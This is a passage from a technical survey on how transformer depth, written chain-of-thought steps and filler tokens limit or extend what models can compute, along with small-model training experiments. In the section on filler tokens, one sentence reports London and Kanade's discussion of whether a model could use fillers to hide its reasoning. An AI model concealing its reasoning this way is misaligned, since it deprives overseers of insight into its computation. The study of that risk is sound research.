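Much shallower solutions probably don't exist for models of modest width. Sanford and colleagues showed this by comparing transformers with networks of computers that have limited memory and exchange messages in rounds. Their proof assumes the standard conjecture that such computers need a number of rounds proportional to log n to tell one ring of n points from two rings of n/2 points each.

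### A chain that doubling can't shorten

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) presents a task that prevents a model from doubling. The prompt contains L tables in the reverse of the order the model needs them, followed by a starting name and then the question. The first lookup uses only the starting name. Each later lookup uses the previous result and a choice the question specifies. For example, the question might ask for the landlord of someone's employer, and the table would have an entry for every combination of a relation and a person.

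For doubling to work, the position holding an entry in the first table would have to compute where the next lookup leads. It can read the second table, which comes earlier in the prompt, but the mask hides the question, which determines whether the next lookup is for a landlord or an employer. The position could compute an answer for every possible relation, but Chen and colleagues make the number of relations too large for this. They also make each table much larger than the one used in the preceding lookup, because otherwise the positions after a table could together copy all of it.

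Doubling works again in an encoder, a transformer without a mask, because every position can attend to the question, so the number of layers needs to grow only with log L. An ordinary text generator, or decoder, should be able to use the same shortcut if the question comes before the tables.

Chen and colleagues proved that a decoder with L layers can't solve the task with L tables if

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

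where n is now the number of tokens in the prompt. Kurtulush calls the product on the left the model's bandwidth. One more layer makes the task easy. The first layer fetches the starting name, each of the others follows one table, and the bandwidth needs to grow only as a power of log n. With L layers, it has to grow as a power of n itself.

The proof extends Faye's problem to a row of people, one for each part of the prompt, with one round of messages per layer. In each round, people show everything they know to those who hold earlier parts, who reply with a limited number of bits and then forget what they were shown. They forget because the mask keeps an earlier token from changing when a later one reads it. Round by round, Chen and colleagues find a large set of possible tables that all lead to the same replies. After L rounds, the person who must answer still can't distinguish many versions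 of the last table, and two of these versions differ in an entry that the question may require.

The argument depends on the mask, so it avoids the barrier that Kolaitis and Sengupta describe for transformers without one. The argument also depends on the choices in the question. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) gives a depth bound for simpler chains, but only by restricting which positions the model can attend to.

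Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues (2026) built on the theorem in *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs*. They used a more general version of the task to find a function that very shallow quantum circuits can compute, but that a constant-depth decoder can compute only with bandwidth that grows as a power of n.

*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) extends that result to models that include linear attention, which takes less computation because it keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of consulting every earlier token. For four tables, five layers of full attention are enough. Three full layers fail on long enough prompts, even if each is followed by 2^48 (about 280 trillion) linear ones. The linear layers add a great deal of serial depth, so the theorem limits rounds of full lookup, not consecutive steps in general.

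### When the guarantee applies

To find the shortest prompt that the theorem of Chen and colleagues covers, we can solve its condition for n:

n = (H × d × p)^(2^(4L))

Qwen-2.5-7B has a bandwidth of 28 × 128 × 16 = 57,344, or about 10^4.76. It has 28 layers, so the exponent is 2^112, or about 5.19 × 10^33. Raising the bandwidth to that power gives about 10^(2.47 × 10^34), which is the prompt length in tokens at which the guarantee first applies. Kurtulush, who published this calculation, concludes that the bound can't apply to any prompt that could physically exist.

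The length is already absurd for much shallower models with the same bandwidth:

| Layers | Shortest prompt the theorem covers, in tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10^76 |
| 2 | 10^1,218 |
| 4 | 10^311,852 |
| 28 | 10^(2.47 × 10^34) |

The first row shows how loose the formula is. For one layer, it guarantees failures only at 10^76 tokens, while Faye's argument already guarantees them for lists of about 4,700 people. The true thresholds for deeper models may also be far lower than the table suggests, but nobody has proved how much lower. The theorem is more useful for comparing designs, since it establishes that making up for a missing layer can take a very large increase in bandwidth.

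Peng and colleagues' theorem covers only one layer, and a model with dozens of layers has more than enough for two lookups. They suspected that the weakness extends to deeper models but acknowledged that their proof does not. They still presented the theorem as a possible root cause of hallucinations. Their first example was a model that got the birthday of Chopin's father wrong although the prompt gave both the father's name and his date of birth. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025) also drew a stronger conclusion, describing recent results on compositional tasks as "suggesting a hard limit" to what language models can do.

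Real models fail on short chains. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families on questions they had to answer from facts in the prompt, without written reasoning. They got at least 94% right for up to three hops, but at six hops Kimi got 29% and the other two did no better than chance. In the k-hop construction, going from three hops to six requires only one extra layer, so these models probably have enough depth in principle. As with the cups, the models may not have learned the method in training, or they may need many of their layers for other work.

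In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), most 8-billion-parameter models were almost perfect on one-hop questions but close to random guessing on two-hop questions. Two hops need very few layers, so the difficulty seems to be learning the method.

The communication argument is even less useful when the facts are in the model's weights. Every position uses the same weights, so no list has to pass from one part of the prompt to another. Yet the models in *ImplicitHop* were worse at combining facts from memory than facts from the prompt. They answered only 37–64% of two-hop questions correctly, even though they had memorized every fact involved.

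## Proofs that written steps add serial depth

Unless TC0 equals NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow the ball under five cups through lists of every length in one forward pass. A transformer that writes down the ball's position after every move can do it easily. In the earlier example, the ball starts at position 1, and the model writes four tokens, one per pass:

| Pass | Position the model reads | Move it looks up | Position it writes |
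|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Swap 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | Swap 3 and 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | Swap 2 and 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | Swap 1 and 4 | 1 |

In each pass, attention retrieves the next move from the prompt, a feed-forward block computes where that move sends the ball, and the model writes the new position as a token. This takes only a few layers, however long the list of moves is. The written position enters the next pass at layer 1, which Li and colleagues describe as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. By writing T tokens, the model can therefore perform T steps that each depend on the one before, with no extra layers.

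### What each length of chain allows

How much a model gains depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input length n. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved most of the results in this table. All rows assume a fixed number of layers, and all but the last assume log precision.

| Written steps | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
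| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages, including the cups, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Everything that a computer can solve |

For chains of logarithmic length, Merrill and Sabharwal proved only that the model stays within L. Li and colleagues lowered this bound to TC0 by trying every possible chain at once. At 17.6 bits per token, as in gpt-oss, there are about n^17.6 possible chains of log₂ n tokens, which is a polynomial number, so a circuit can have a separate part for each chain. Each part checks whether the model would have written each token in its chain after the ones before it. Only one chain passes every check, and the circuit outputs its answer. The depth stays constant because the checks run in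 parallel. This method fails for chains of n tokens because the number of possible chains then grows exponentially.

Counting operations gives one upper limit on what longer chains can compute. A model that reads n tokens and writes t runs at most n + t passes, and in each pass it compares a query with at most n + t keys. An ordinary program can therefore imitate it in about (n + t)² operations, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a chain of polynomial length can't solve problems outside P. Memory sets another limit. The program has to store only the written tokens, since it can recompute everything else from the text, so a chain of n tokens can't solve problems that need much more than n units of memory.

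Chains of polynomial length are enough to solve the P-complete problems from the circuit proofs, such as following rules with several premises. n² steps are enough to determine connectivity in a network with one-way connections. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is likely impractical.

### Rebuilding a Turing machine's tape

The proof for P relies on simulating a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can calculate anything an ordinary computer can. The machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed number of internal states. At each step, it uses its current state and the symbol under the head to look up a rule in a table. The rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head and the next state.

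The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the new state, the symbol written and the move. It has no copy of the tape, so before each step it has to work out which symbol is under the head. Kolaitis and Sengupta divide this into three operations:

1. Add up all the moves so far to find the head's position.
2. Find the most recent earlier step at which the head was in the same place.
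3. Read the symbol that the machine wrote at that step.

Suppose the machine has taken five steps. The tokens record the last two columns of this table, and the model has to recover the cell numbers.

| Step | Cell under the head | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | Right |
| 2 | 1 | B | Right |
| 3 | 2 | C | Left |
| 4 | 1 | D | Left |
| 5 | 0 | E | Right |

The moves add up to 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the head is now at cell 1. It was there at steps 2 and 4, and it wrote D on the more recent visit, so it now reads D. If the head had never been there, the cell would still hold its original content, either an input symbol or a blank. A feed-forward block then applies the machine's rules, and the model writes the next token. Simulating t steps of the machine takes t tokens, plus one for each output symbol.

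Adding up the moves is awkward because attention computes averages. Over the five steps above, it returns 1/5 instead of 1, and when the head comes back to the same cell later, the average is a different fraction. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a device they call the layer-norm hash. It uses layer normalisation, an operation that rescales vectors and that transformers already contain. For a cell number x, the model builds a vector proportional to (x, 1, −x, −1) and scales it to length one, which removes the denominator. The product of the vectors for cells q and k is

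(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)),

which equals 1 only if q = k. Attention therefore gives its highest score to earlier visits to the same cell, and another term in the score picks out the latest visit.

The scores for neighbouring cells are very close. For cells 3 and 4 the product is 0.997, and for cells 1,000 and 1,001 it falls short of 1 by about 5 × 10⁻¹³, a difference far too small to show up in a 32-bit number. The proof gets around this by assuming log precision, which supplies more bits as the text grows, and attention that reads only the positions with the highest score, averaging them if there are several. Merrill and Sabharwal also change the mask and the normalisation slightly.

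Softmax attention always gives some weight to every position, so near-ties would blur the result. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, avoided this problem by simulating a counter machine instead. Its memory is a few whole numbers, which it can only add to, subtract from and test for zero. It can still compute anything a Turing machine can, though often much more slowly. At each step the model writes down which rule the machine applied. The model can then find any counter's value by counting how often each rule appears in the text, which softmax attention does well.

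Counting ignores the order of the symbols, so a basic version of the construction can't recognise palindromes. Jiang and colleagues therefore add a relative position encoding, a fixed rule for which earlier positions each position can single out. The model pads the text until its length, written in binary, encodes where a given symbol occurs in the input. For an input of 100 symbols, that length has at least 102 binary digits, so the text is more than 10³⁰ tokens long. The theorem therefore establishes what softmax transformers can compute eventually, but not that they can do so efficiently. Jiang and colleagues leave the number of steps to later work.

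### Evaluating a circuit one gate at a time

Li and colleagues found a more direct construction, in which the model evaluates a Boolean circuit. They number the gates so that each comes after the gates it depends on, and the model writes the value of one gate per token. The position encoding specifies the next gate's type and the positions of its inputs. Attention fetches the input values, and a feed-forward block applies AND, OR or NOT.

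For example, a small circuit might compute "x₂ and not x₁" for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The model first writes 1 for the NOT gate. In the next pass it reads this 1 and x₂, and writes 1 for the AND gate. The number of tokens grows with the number of gates, whatever the circuit's depth, so a chain of ten thousand gates takes no more tokens than ten thousand gates arranged in ten layers.

This works even with constant precision, provided the model's width grows with log n. Without written steps, constant-precision transformers can only solve problems in AC0, which is provably smaller than P. The gain from written steps is therefore certain here, whereas for log precision it depends on TC0 being smaller than P.

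The construction's position encodings contain the circuit, so every input length needs its own model. As with non-uniform circuits, the designer could build in answers to problems that no program can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation rules this out by using the same weights for every length.

### How many steps a problem needs

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved minimum lengths for chains of thought in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*. They assumed hard attention, where each head reads only one position.

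Their simplest case is parity, the problem of determining whether N bits contain an even number of ones. A long chain isn't obviously necessary, because although each head looks at only one position, every bit can influence which one. For instance, one head can determine whether any bit is 0, because it can look at a 0 if there is one.

The proof fixes a small share of the bits so that the attention heads focus on them. Everything the model then computes from the input depends on only a limited number of the remaining bits. This includes each token in the chain, so fixing a limited number of further bits per token settles the whole chain, including the answer. If the chain is short compared with N, some bits are still free. Flipping any of them changes the parity but not the model's answer, so the model must sometimes be wrong. The chain therefore has to grow in proportion to N.

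| Problem | Minimum length grows as | Best chain they give |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N | The parity after each bit |
| Product of two N-digit binary numbers | N | N log N steps, using a Fourier transform |
| Median of N numbers | N | A list of the smaller half |
| Path through a network with E connections and V points | E log V | A breadth-first search |

The multiplication method taught in school takes about N² steps, so a better algorithm shortens the chain considerably. For regular languages, however, the model needs either no chain at all or one that grows in proportion to the input, as it does for the cups.

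The number of written steps can grow in proportion to N and still be smaller than N. By combining moves in pairs, a deep model could in principle process thousands per pass and write the ball's position only occasionally. Amiri and colleagues trained small transformers on parity, and the models still succeeded when they wrote only about every third step.

The bounds concern worst cases and depend on the assumption about attention. Parity, multiplication and the median all lie in TC0, and some other theoretical transformers can compute parity with no chain. Trained transformers still have trouble with long parity problems. Hahn and Rofin traced this to the answer's dependence on every bit, which means that small changes to the weights ruin the solution. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic model could learn a much shorter chain for any of these problems.

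### One long chain or many short ones

A model can write many short chains and take the most common answer instead of writing one long chain. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, compared the two approaches on networks made of two separate, identical pieces, where the task is to decide which of two given points is connected to the starting point.

If L is not contained in TC0, one chain of polynomial length can solve this problem, but a majority vote among polynomially many chains of constant length is barely more accurate than random guessing. Each short chain is a TC0 computation, and they can all run in parallel. The vote adds only one majority gate, so the whole procedure stays in TC0.

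To study chains that grow with the problem, Mirtaheri and colleagues analysed a simplified graph search in which each step reveals the neighbours of one point. If the graph is two separate paths with L connections each, L − 1 steps are enough. With at most (L − 2)/2 steps, the search is right exactly half the time, so taking a vote over repeated searches doesn't help, however many are run.

The exponential gap appears in a network with d junctions in a row. Two routes lead from each junction to the next, one with l connections and the other with 2l, and the search can't tell at the start which is shorter. It may only query points that it has already discovered. For d = 1,000, their formulas give the following results:

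| Steps in one search | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1.2 × l × d | At most 50% plus about 10⁻¹¹ percentage points |
| 2.4 × l × d | At least 99.9999% |

Even the smaller budget exceeds the l × d connections in the shortest path, but a search that short succeeds only if it guesses correctly at most of the junctions. A majority vote would need roughly 10²⁶ searches to turn such a small advantage into a reliable answer, while a single search only needs to be twice as long.

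Nobody has proved that transformers are limited to this kind of search, and the doubling constructions show that a deep model could look many connections ahead in one pass. But small trained models behaved much as the simplified search predicts. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained four-layer models on networks with five junctions and extra dead ends. Models that had learned to write only the shortest path seemed to guess at each junction, which would succeed once in 768 attempts, while those that had learned to write out the whole search, including wrong turns, were always right. In three open models with 32 billion parameters, voting across chains became useful only when single chains were long enough to beat chance, at roughly a thousand tokens.

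### What filler tokens add

Filler tokens also give a model more passes through its layers, but they add width rather than serial depth. Each one is another position where the model can compute and store something. Like the dots in Wei and colleagues' test, fillers carry no result back to layer 1, because they are the same whatever the model has computed.

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that with polynomially many fillers, which they call pause tokens, constant-precision transformers can solve exactly the problems in AC0, and log-precision transformers exactly those in TC0. Their construction uses the extra width to give each gate and wire of a circuit its own filler token. One transformer layer copies values from gates to wires, and the next combines them at the following gates. A circuit with a million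 gates in ten layers therefore needs more than a million fillers but only 20 transformer layers.

In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal found the same TC0 limit for a model with averaging hard attention. They also showed that repeating layers more often as the input grows adds serial depth, which padding alone can't do, as the survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) explains. So if TC0 is smaller than NC1, a fixed-depth transformer can't track the cups through lists of every length with any polynomial number of dots, but it can if it writes one position per move.

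London and Kanade proved that fillers let a constant-precision model solve new problems if each input length may have its own weights. Circuits of some fixed polynomial size can simulate a model without fillers, and AC0 contains problems that need larger circuits. They could not prove a gain for log precision, because attention between all pairs of n tokens already uses about n² connections and the strongest known lower bounds for TC0 circuits are below n².

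Fillers can still make a parallel problem easier to learn. In an ordinary text generator, the last input position is the only one that can attend to the whole input, so each filler placed after it adds another position that can. London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers on parity. Without fillers, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits, and with one filler per bit, accuracy was much higher. The fillers helped only because training included extra labels for whether the input contained at least one 1, at least two, and so on. With the final answer as the only label, no version beat chance.

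Amiri and colleagues proved that models whose heads read only one position would need a chain of dots of more than polynomial length to solve parity, but only N steps if they write out parities. London and Kanade also consider whether a model could use fillers to hide its reasoning. They think the risk is limited because the hidden work would have to be parallel.

### Whether training finds these solutions

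The constructions choose the weights by hand, and Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that they don't show a model can learn to use its written steps well. The proven limits on what transformers can compute are safer to apply to trained models, because training can't produce a solution that the architecture can't express.

A model might also learn to write correct chains of the lengths it saw in training but fail on longer ones. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied this with an idealised learner that sees every correct chain up to some length and chooses a transformer that fits them all, favouring simple ones. Earlier work showed that such a learner succeeds on longer inputs if a C-RASP program can solve the task. C-RASP is a small language whose programs mainly count symbols and compare the counts.

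Kraus and colleagues proved that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, every yes-or-no problem that C-RASP can solve with written steps lies in TC0. The extra power of CoT therefore disappears if the method must also be guaranteed in this way to work on longer problems. For the cups, if TC0 is smaller than NC1, there is no training length beyond which the learner always gets longer lists right.

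Jiang and colleagues' counter machines don't contradict this, even though they run in C-RASP and can compute anything about inputs whose symbol order doesn't matter. Such an input is fully described by how often each symbol occurs, and there are only polynomially many possible combinations of counts, so a TC0 circuit designed for one input length can contain a table of all the answers.

Two operations cause the difficulty. The model has to fetch an item from an arbitrary place in a long text, such as the 437th move, and it has to find the latest of several entries about the same thing. The Turing-machine simulation relies on both. Kraus and colleagues propose a change to the text for each:

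- **Signpost tokens.** Each item in the input gets its own label, which the chain repeats when it refers to the item. The model can then match labels instead of working out positions.
- **Value changes.** The chain records changes, such as "0 to 1", instead of the current value. If a cell starts at 0 and the chain contains two changes from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0, the value must now be 1. The model can find this by counting, without knowing which entry came last.

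They proved that, with both changes and an unlimited supply of labels, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine on inputs longer than those in training. The chain's length grows only in proportion to the machine's running time. Multi-digit numbers can't provide the unlimited supply of labels, because their digits come from a fixed vocabulary. But a real model has a limited context, so it needs at most half as many labels as its context has tokens.

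Kraus and colleagues tested the remedy by training six-layer transformers on problems of length up to 30 and evaluating them on problems up to twice as long. On parity, models that recorded value changes succeeded across the whole range, whereas models that used the usual chain failed. When the models tracked permutations of five objects, signposts extended good performance to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding value changes improved performance further. Adding signposts to a prompt's worked examples also generally helped three older open models, the largest of which was Llama 3.3 70B.

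The right position encoding can also help models handle inputs longer than those they trained on. Jiang and colleagues trained models on binary arithmetic problems, such as recognising primes, with inputs of up to 100 symbols. With their relative encoding, the models were right every time on inputs of up to 300 symbols, compared with at most 0.4% of the time beyond the training length without it. Kraus and colleagues note that nobody has yet trained a language model with this encoding.

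These theorems describe an idealised learner, while real training adjusts the weights gradually by gradient descent. According to Kraus and colleagues, *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves a result for gradient descent on permutation tracking, but it also needs a growing supply of labels, one for each step. Kraus and colleagues say how gradient descent could achieve this reliably in general remains an open question. Their value-change format is also hard to apply to everyday problems, where the "cells" are often unclear.

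## Experiments on small transformers trained for serial tasks

The theorems describe what a transformer can compute with ideal weights, but not whether training will find those weights. Researchers study this by training small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks. The training data contains only examples of the task, such as random lists of permutations, so the model can't succeed by recalling facts. Researchers also know how many dependent steps each problem takes and can change the number of layers while keeping everything else the same.

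When a small transformer learns a serial task, this proves that it has enough layers for the task and that training can find a solution. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have too few layers or training may have missed a solution that exists. Neither result shows what a large language model has learned. Large models usually have more layers, but they learn from ordinary text, which rarely contains long lists of permutations with the correct result after each one.

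### Separating extra depth from extra information

Li and colleagues tested their theory of written steps on four tasks.

| Task | Input | Steps the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Composing permutations | Random permutations of five objects | The combined permutation so far |
| Iterated squaring | A number, a prime below 1,000 and how often to square | The remainder after each squaring |
| Circuit evaluation | A random Boolean circuit, gate by gate | Each gate's type, input values and output |
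| Modular addition | Numbers from 0 to 6 | The running total, modulo 7 |

All models had a width of 512 and eight attention heads, but Li and colleagues varied the number of layers and the length of the problems. They trained each model for a million rounds on batches of 64 new examples. They also compared models that wrote steps with models that received the same steps only as "hints", which a model had to predict during training but couldn't read back. This comparison matters because written steps give a model both extra serial depth and information about how to solve the problem, while hints give it only the information.

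On permutations, models that wrote steps solved the task, while those that didn't mostly stayed near 20% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing a number from 1 to 5. With written steps, one layer was enough for iterated squaring. Written steps also always beat hints on circuits, and the advantage was largest for shallow models. A chain counted as correct only if the model predicted every token in it.

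The experiment shows that written steps help far more than the same information given as labels, but not that the tasks are impossible without them. Other researchers have trained transformers to compose permutations of five objects almost perfectly in one pass, using an easier input format. Li and colleagues spelled out each permutation in seven tokens, so their models first had to assemble it from those tokens. Iterated squaring also has a shortcut when the modulus is prime, because the exponent can be reduced first, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version doesn't meet the usual conditions for hardness. Modular addition lies in TC0, and shallow models with hints did well on it at moderate lengths, but written steps still helped with longer inputs. Some of the benefit therefore comes from making the task easier to learn, even when a single pass has enough depth.

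Kraus and colleagues found that permutations of five objects were harder for models to learn than parity or Boolean formulas, even with a full chain of written steps. Results depended more on the random starting weights, and the models often retrieved the wrong label on longer lists. Each step takes many tokens in this format, and Kraus and colleagues suspect that their models needed more training.

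### How many layers a list of moves takes

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) tested whether training finds solutions that use far fewer layers than there are moves in the input. They trained models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 state-tracking tasks. Each input had 100 moves, and the model had to give the state after each move. With enough layers, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every task. Parity needed only two layers. The table shows results for permutations, as percent accuracy averaged over all 100 positions. Even permutations are those that an even number of swaps can produce.

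| Layers | Five objects, best run | Five objects, median run | Five objects, even only, best run | Four objects, best run | Four objects, even only, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.8 | 11.0 | 23.1 | 17.6 | 35.4 |
| 6 | 28.4 | 24.3 | 98.8 | 44.8 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 51.8 | 37.6 | 100 | 72.5 | 98.0 |
| 10 | 94.8 | 59.0 | 100 | 97.1 | 99.1 |
| 13 | 99.3 | 91.2 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 |

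Depth helps, but the order of difficulty doesn't follow the complexity classes. Permutations of four objects lie in TC0, yet they took as many layers to pass 99% as permutations of five. The even permutations of five objects, which lie outside TC0 unless TC0 equals NC1, took the fewest layers of the four tasks. The classes describe what happens as lists grow without limit, and at 100 moves other differences can matter more. Liu and colleagues point out that tasks with more states have more informative labels. Their even-permutation tasks also used only two or three different moves, while the others used eight.

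Training was unreliable. With ten layers and five objects, the best run reached 95% and the median run 59%, and some models got worse as training went on.

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal measured how the input length a model can handle grows with depth. The inputs were lists of even permutations of five objects, with all 60 allowed as moves. One series of models had a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers, and another had six layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. Training directly on long lists failed, so they started with two permutations and repeatedly doubled the length, up to 128 in some runs and 512 in others. For each model size, they recorded the last position at which the best run was at least 95% accurate.

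The results for depth fit the line

d = 4.8 × log₂ n − 15.8,

where d is the number of layers and n the number of permutations. The next table compares this line with the lengths that their construction guarantees.

| Layers | Length on the fitted line | Length the construction guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 | 1 |
| 12 | 55 | 2 |
| 18 | 132 | 8 |
| 24 | 313 | 16 |

At these depths, the trained models outperformed the construction, although they needed slightly more layers for each doubling of the length (4.8 instead of 4). Extra width helped much less, adding only about seven permutations per doubling. Increasing the width from 128 to 1,024 raised the length from about 9 to 30, while the number of weights in each layer grew roughly 64-fold.

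This is good evidence that depth matters more than width for this task. It is weaker evidence that the length grows exponentially with depth, as the theory predicts. The length on the fitted line increases 13-fold between 6 and 24 layers, and growth with the square of the depth would give a similar 16-fold increase. The 24-layer models also had eight training runs, while some other sizes had only three, which favours the 24-layer models because only the best run counts.

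The choice of moves also matters. With six layers, Liu and colleagues' best model averaged 98.8% over 100 moves on even permutations of five objects, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's line gives a length of 23 at that depth. The experiments differed in training and scoring, but also in the task itself, because Liu and colleagues used three moves and Merrill and Sabharwal used 60. A layer count from one experiment therefore doesn't carry over to another task, even one with the same states and number of steps.

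Very shallow models fail on fairly short sequences. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), an ordinary two-layer transformer with two million parameters did no better than chance on sequences of more than eight permutations of five objects, even with eight times the standard training budget.

### Which algorithm the models learn

A model could track a state by updating it once per layer, but a 12-layer model would then lose track after about 12 updates. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) investigated what trained models do instead. They generated a million lists of 100 permutations of either three or five objects and used 90% of the lists for training. Most of their models started from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model pretrained on general text, and others started from random weights.

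They compared four possible algorithms:

- **Step by step:** each layer applies one more move.
- **All at once:** a fixed number of layers finds the result for any length, which is possible for three objects.
- **Pairing:** each layer doubles the number of moves that the model has combined.
- **Parity, then pairing:** early layers determine whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and pairing finds the rest.

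To tell these apart, they changed the first permutation in a list so that the model gave a different answer. They then restored the original internal vectors for the beginning of the list, in one layer at a time, and checked whether the original answer returned. If a model combines permutations in pairs, the stretch they have to restore doubles in length with each layer. They also trained simple classifiers to read the current state from the vectors at each layer.

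Both tests pointed to pairing, with or without the parity step. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of step-by-step updating or, even for three objects, of the all-at-once method. They note that a model using a given algorithm must show the matching patterns, but that the patterns don't prove the model uses it. Still, pairing explains how 12 layers can handle 100 moves, since seven doublings are enough.

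Liu and colleagues found another shortcut in a model that tracked the position of a walker moving between two walls. Some attention heads picked out the last time the walker was at a wall. Moves before that time don't affect the walker's current position.

Chance strongly influenced which algorithm a model learned. In some cases, the only difference between a model that used parity and one that didn't was the order of the training examples. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms. Pythia models tended to learn plain pairing if they had already trained on text, and the parity version if they started from random weights. Model size made little difference. Li, Guo and Andreas could also affect the outcome, for example by training a model on parity first. So an experiment on a model trained from scratch can give the wrong idea of how a pretrained model solves the same task,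 even if both have the same architecture.

Whether a model learns an algorithm can also depend on its training data. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) analyses a simplified transformer that can either trace paths through a network or predict that two points are connected because both have many links. The second method often works on random networks but fails on ones designed to make it fail. With L layers, tracing works if the shortest path between any two connected points has at most 3^L steps, or 27 for three layers. The paper proves that training favours tracing if the training networks stay within this limit.

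### Failures outside the training data

The learned shortcuts often fail on inputs that differ from those in training. Li, Guo and Andreas found that accuracy was nearly perfect up to about the training length and then fell steeply. Models that used plain pairing generally stayed accurate on longer inputs than models that computed parity first. The parity models still correctly predicted whether the number of swaps was odd or even at lengths where they no longer predicted the arrangement correctly.

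Liu and colleagues trained models on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Each training bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, and accuracy dropped when the models were tested on strings where 1s were more or less common. This is probably because the models count the 1s and have learned which counts are odd. In 100 random bits, the number of 1s is almost always between 35 and 65, so training almost never includes a count of 90. A model that flipped a stored bit at every 1 would not have this weakness.

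An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a stored state after every token, handled both the changed mix of bits and longer sequences perfectly. A transformer did too when it wrote down the state after every step and had a built-in bias toward recent tokens. For transformers that didn't write down the states, changing how they represented positions improved results on longer sequences but didn't make them perfect. The LSTM also depended less on complete labels. When only a small share of the states were revealed in training, transformers could fail to learn permutations of five objects, while the LSTM still succeeded.

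*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) reports the same contrast when models track five objects through 256 swaps. An ordinary transformer found the final arrangement 0.85% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among the 120 possible arrangements, while a model that carries a state forward succeeded 97.3% of the time. When the moves could be any permutation instead of only swaps, no model got above about 1.4% after 256 moves.

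A model can also have enough layers and not use them. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) trained small models to sort lists of 16 items. Some sorted using only one attention layer, even when they had four, and these failed on longer lists. Every four-layer model that used more than one layer succeeded on longer lists. The starting weights influenced how many layers a model used.

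More supervision doesn't necessarily help a transformer learn a serial task. *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (2022) trained models on chains of 12 variables, each defined in terms of another. The model could learn to work out the last variable without following the chain. Models trained on both the early variables and the last one did worse at extending the chain to unseen positions than models trained only on the early ones.

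### Training models to use dots

In Wei and colleagues' test, dots before the answer didn't help, but the models hadn't been trained to use them. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained models to do so. Their main task was 3SUM, in which the model gets a list of multi-digit items and has to decide whether any three add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. For 75, 22 and 13 the answer is yes, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in 0.

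The task suits filler tokens because it involves many combinations but little serial depth. Each dot can sum one pair of items, the next layer can search for a third item that completes each pair, and the final position can check whether any dot has a match. About n² dots can therefore cover roughly n³ combinations of n items.

Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on ten million examples. With six items, it learned the task with or without dots. With 12 items, it was right every time with dots and 66% of the time without them, which was close to chance. The version without dots did worse even though it had made five times as many passes through the training data.

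To check that the model used the dots for useful computation, Pfau and colleagues froze the trained model and retrained only its last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. An efficient method would need about that many, because the full set covered each pair twice. In a version of the problem so easy that the model needed no dots, 2% of them were enough.

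In another task, the model had to count pairs that add up to zero, but the digits were disguised and the prompt gave the disguise only at the end. The best of five runs got 78.7% right with no extra tokens, 93.6% with filler tokens and 95.1% with written steps. The fillers in this task included a copy of the question, so the model could process the question again after the disguise had been given.

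Learning to use dots was difficult. The successful 3SUM models had trained on an equal mix of dots and written solutions that listed the sum of every pair, so the examples demonstrated a method the model could carry out in parallel. Models trained only on dots reached about 71% with 14 items, no better than without dots. Eight of nine models also failed to benefit from dots when the written solutions in the mix were more like those a person might write, with later steps depending on earlier ones.

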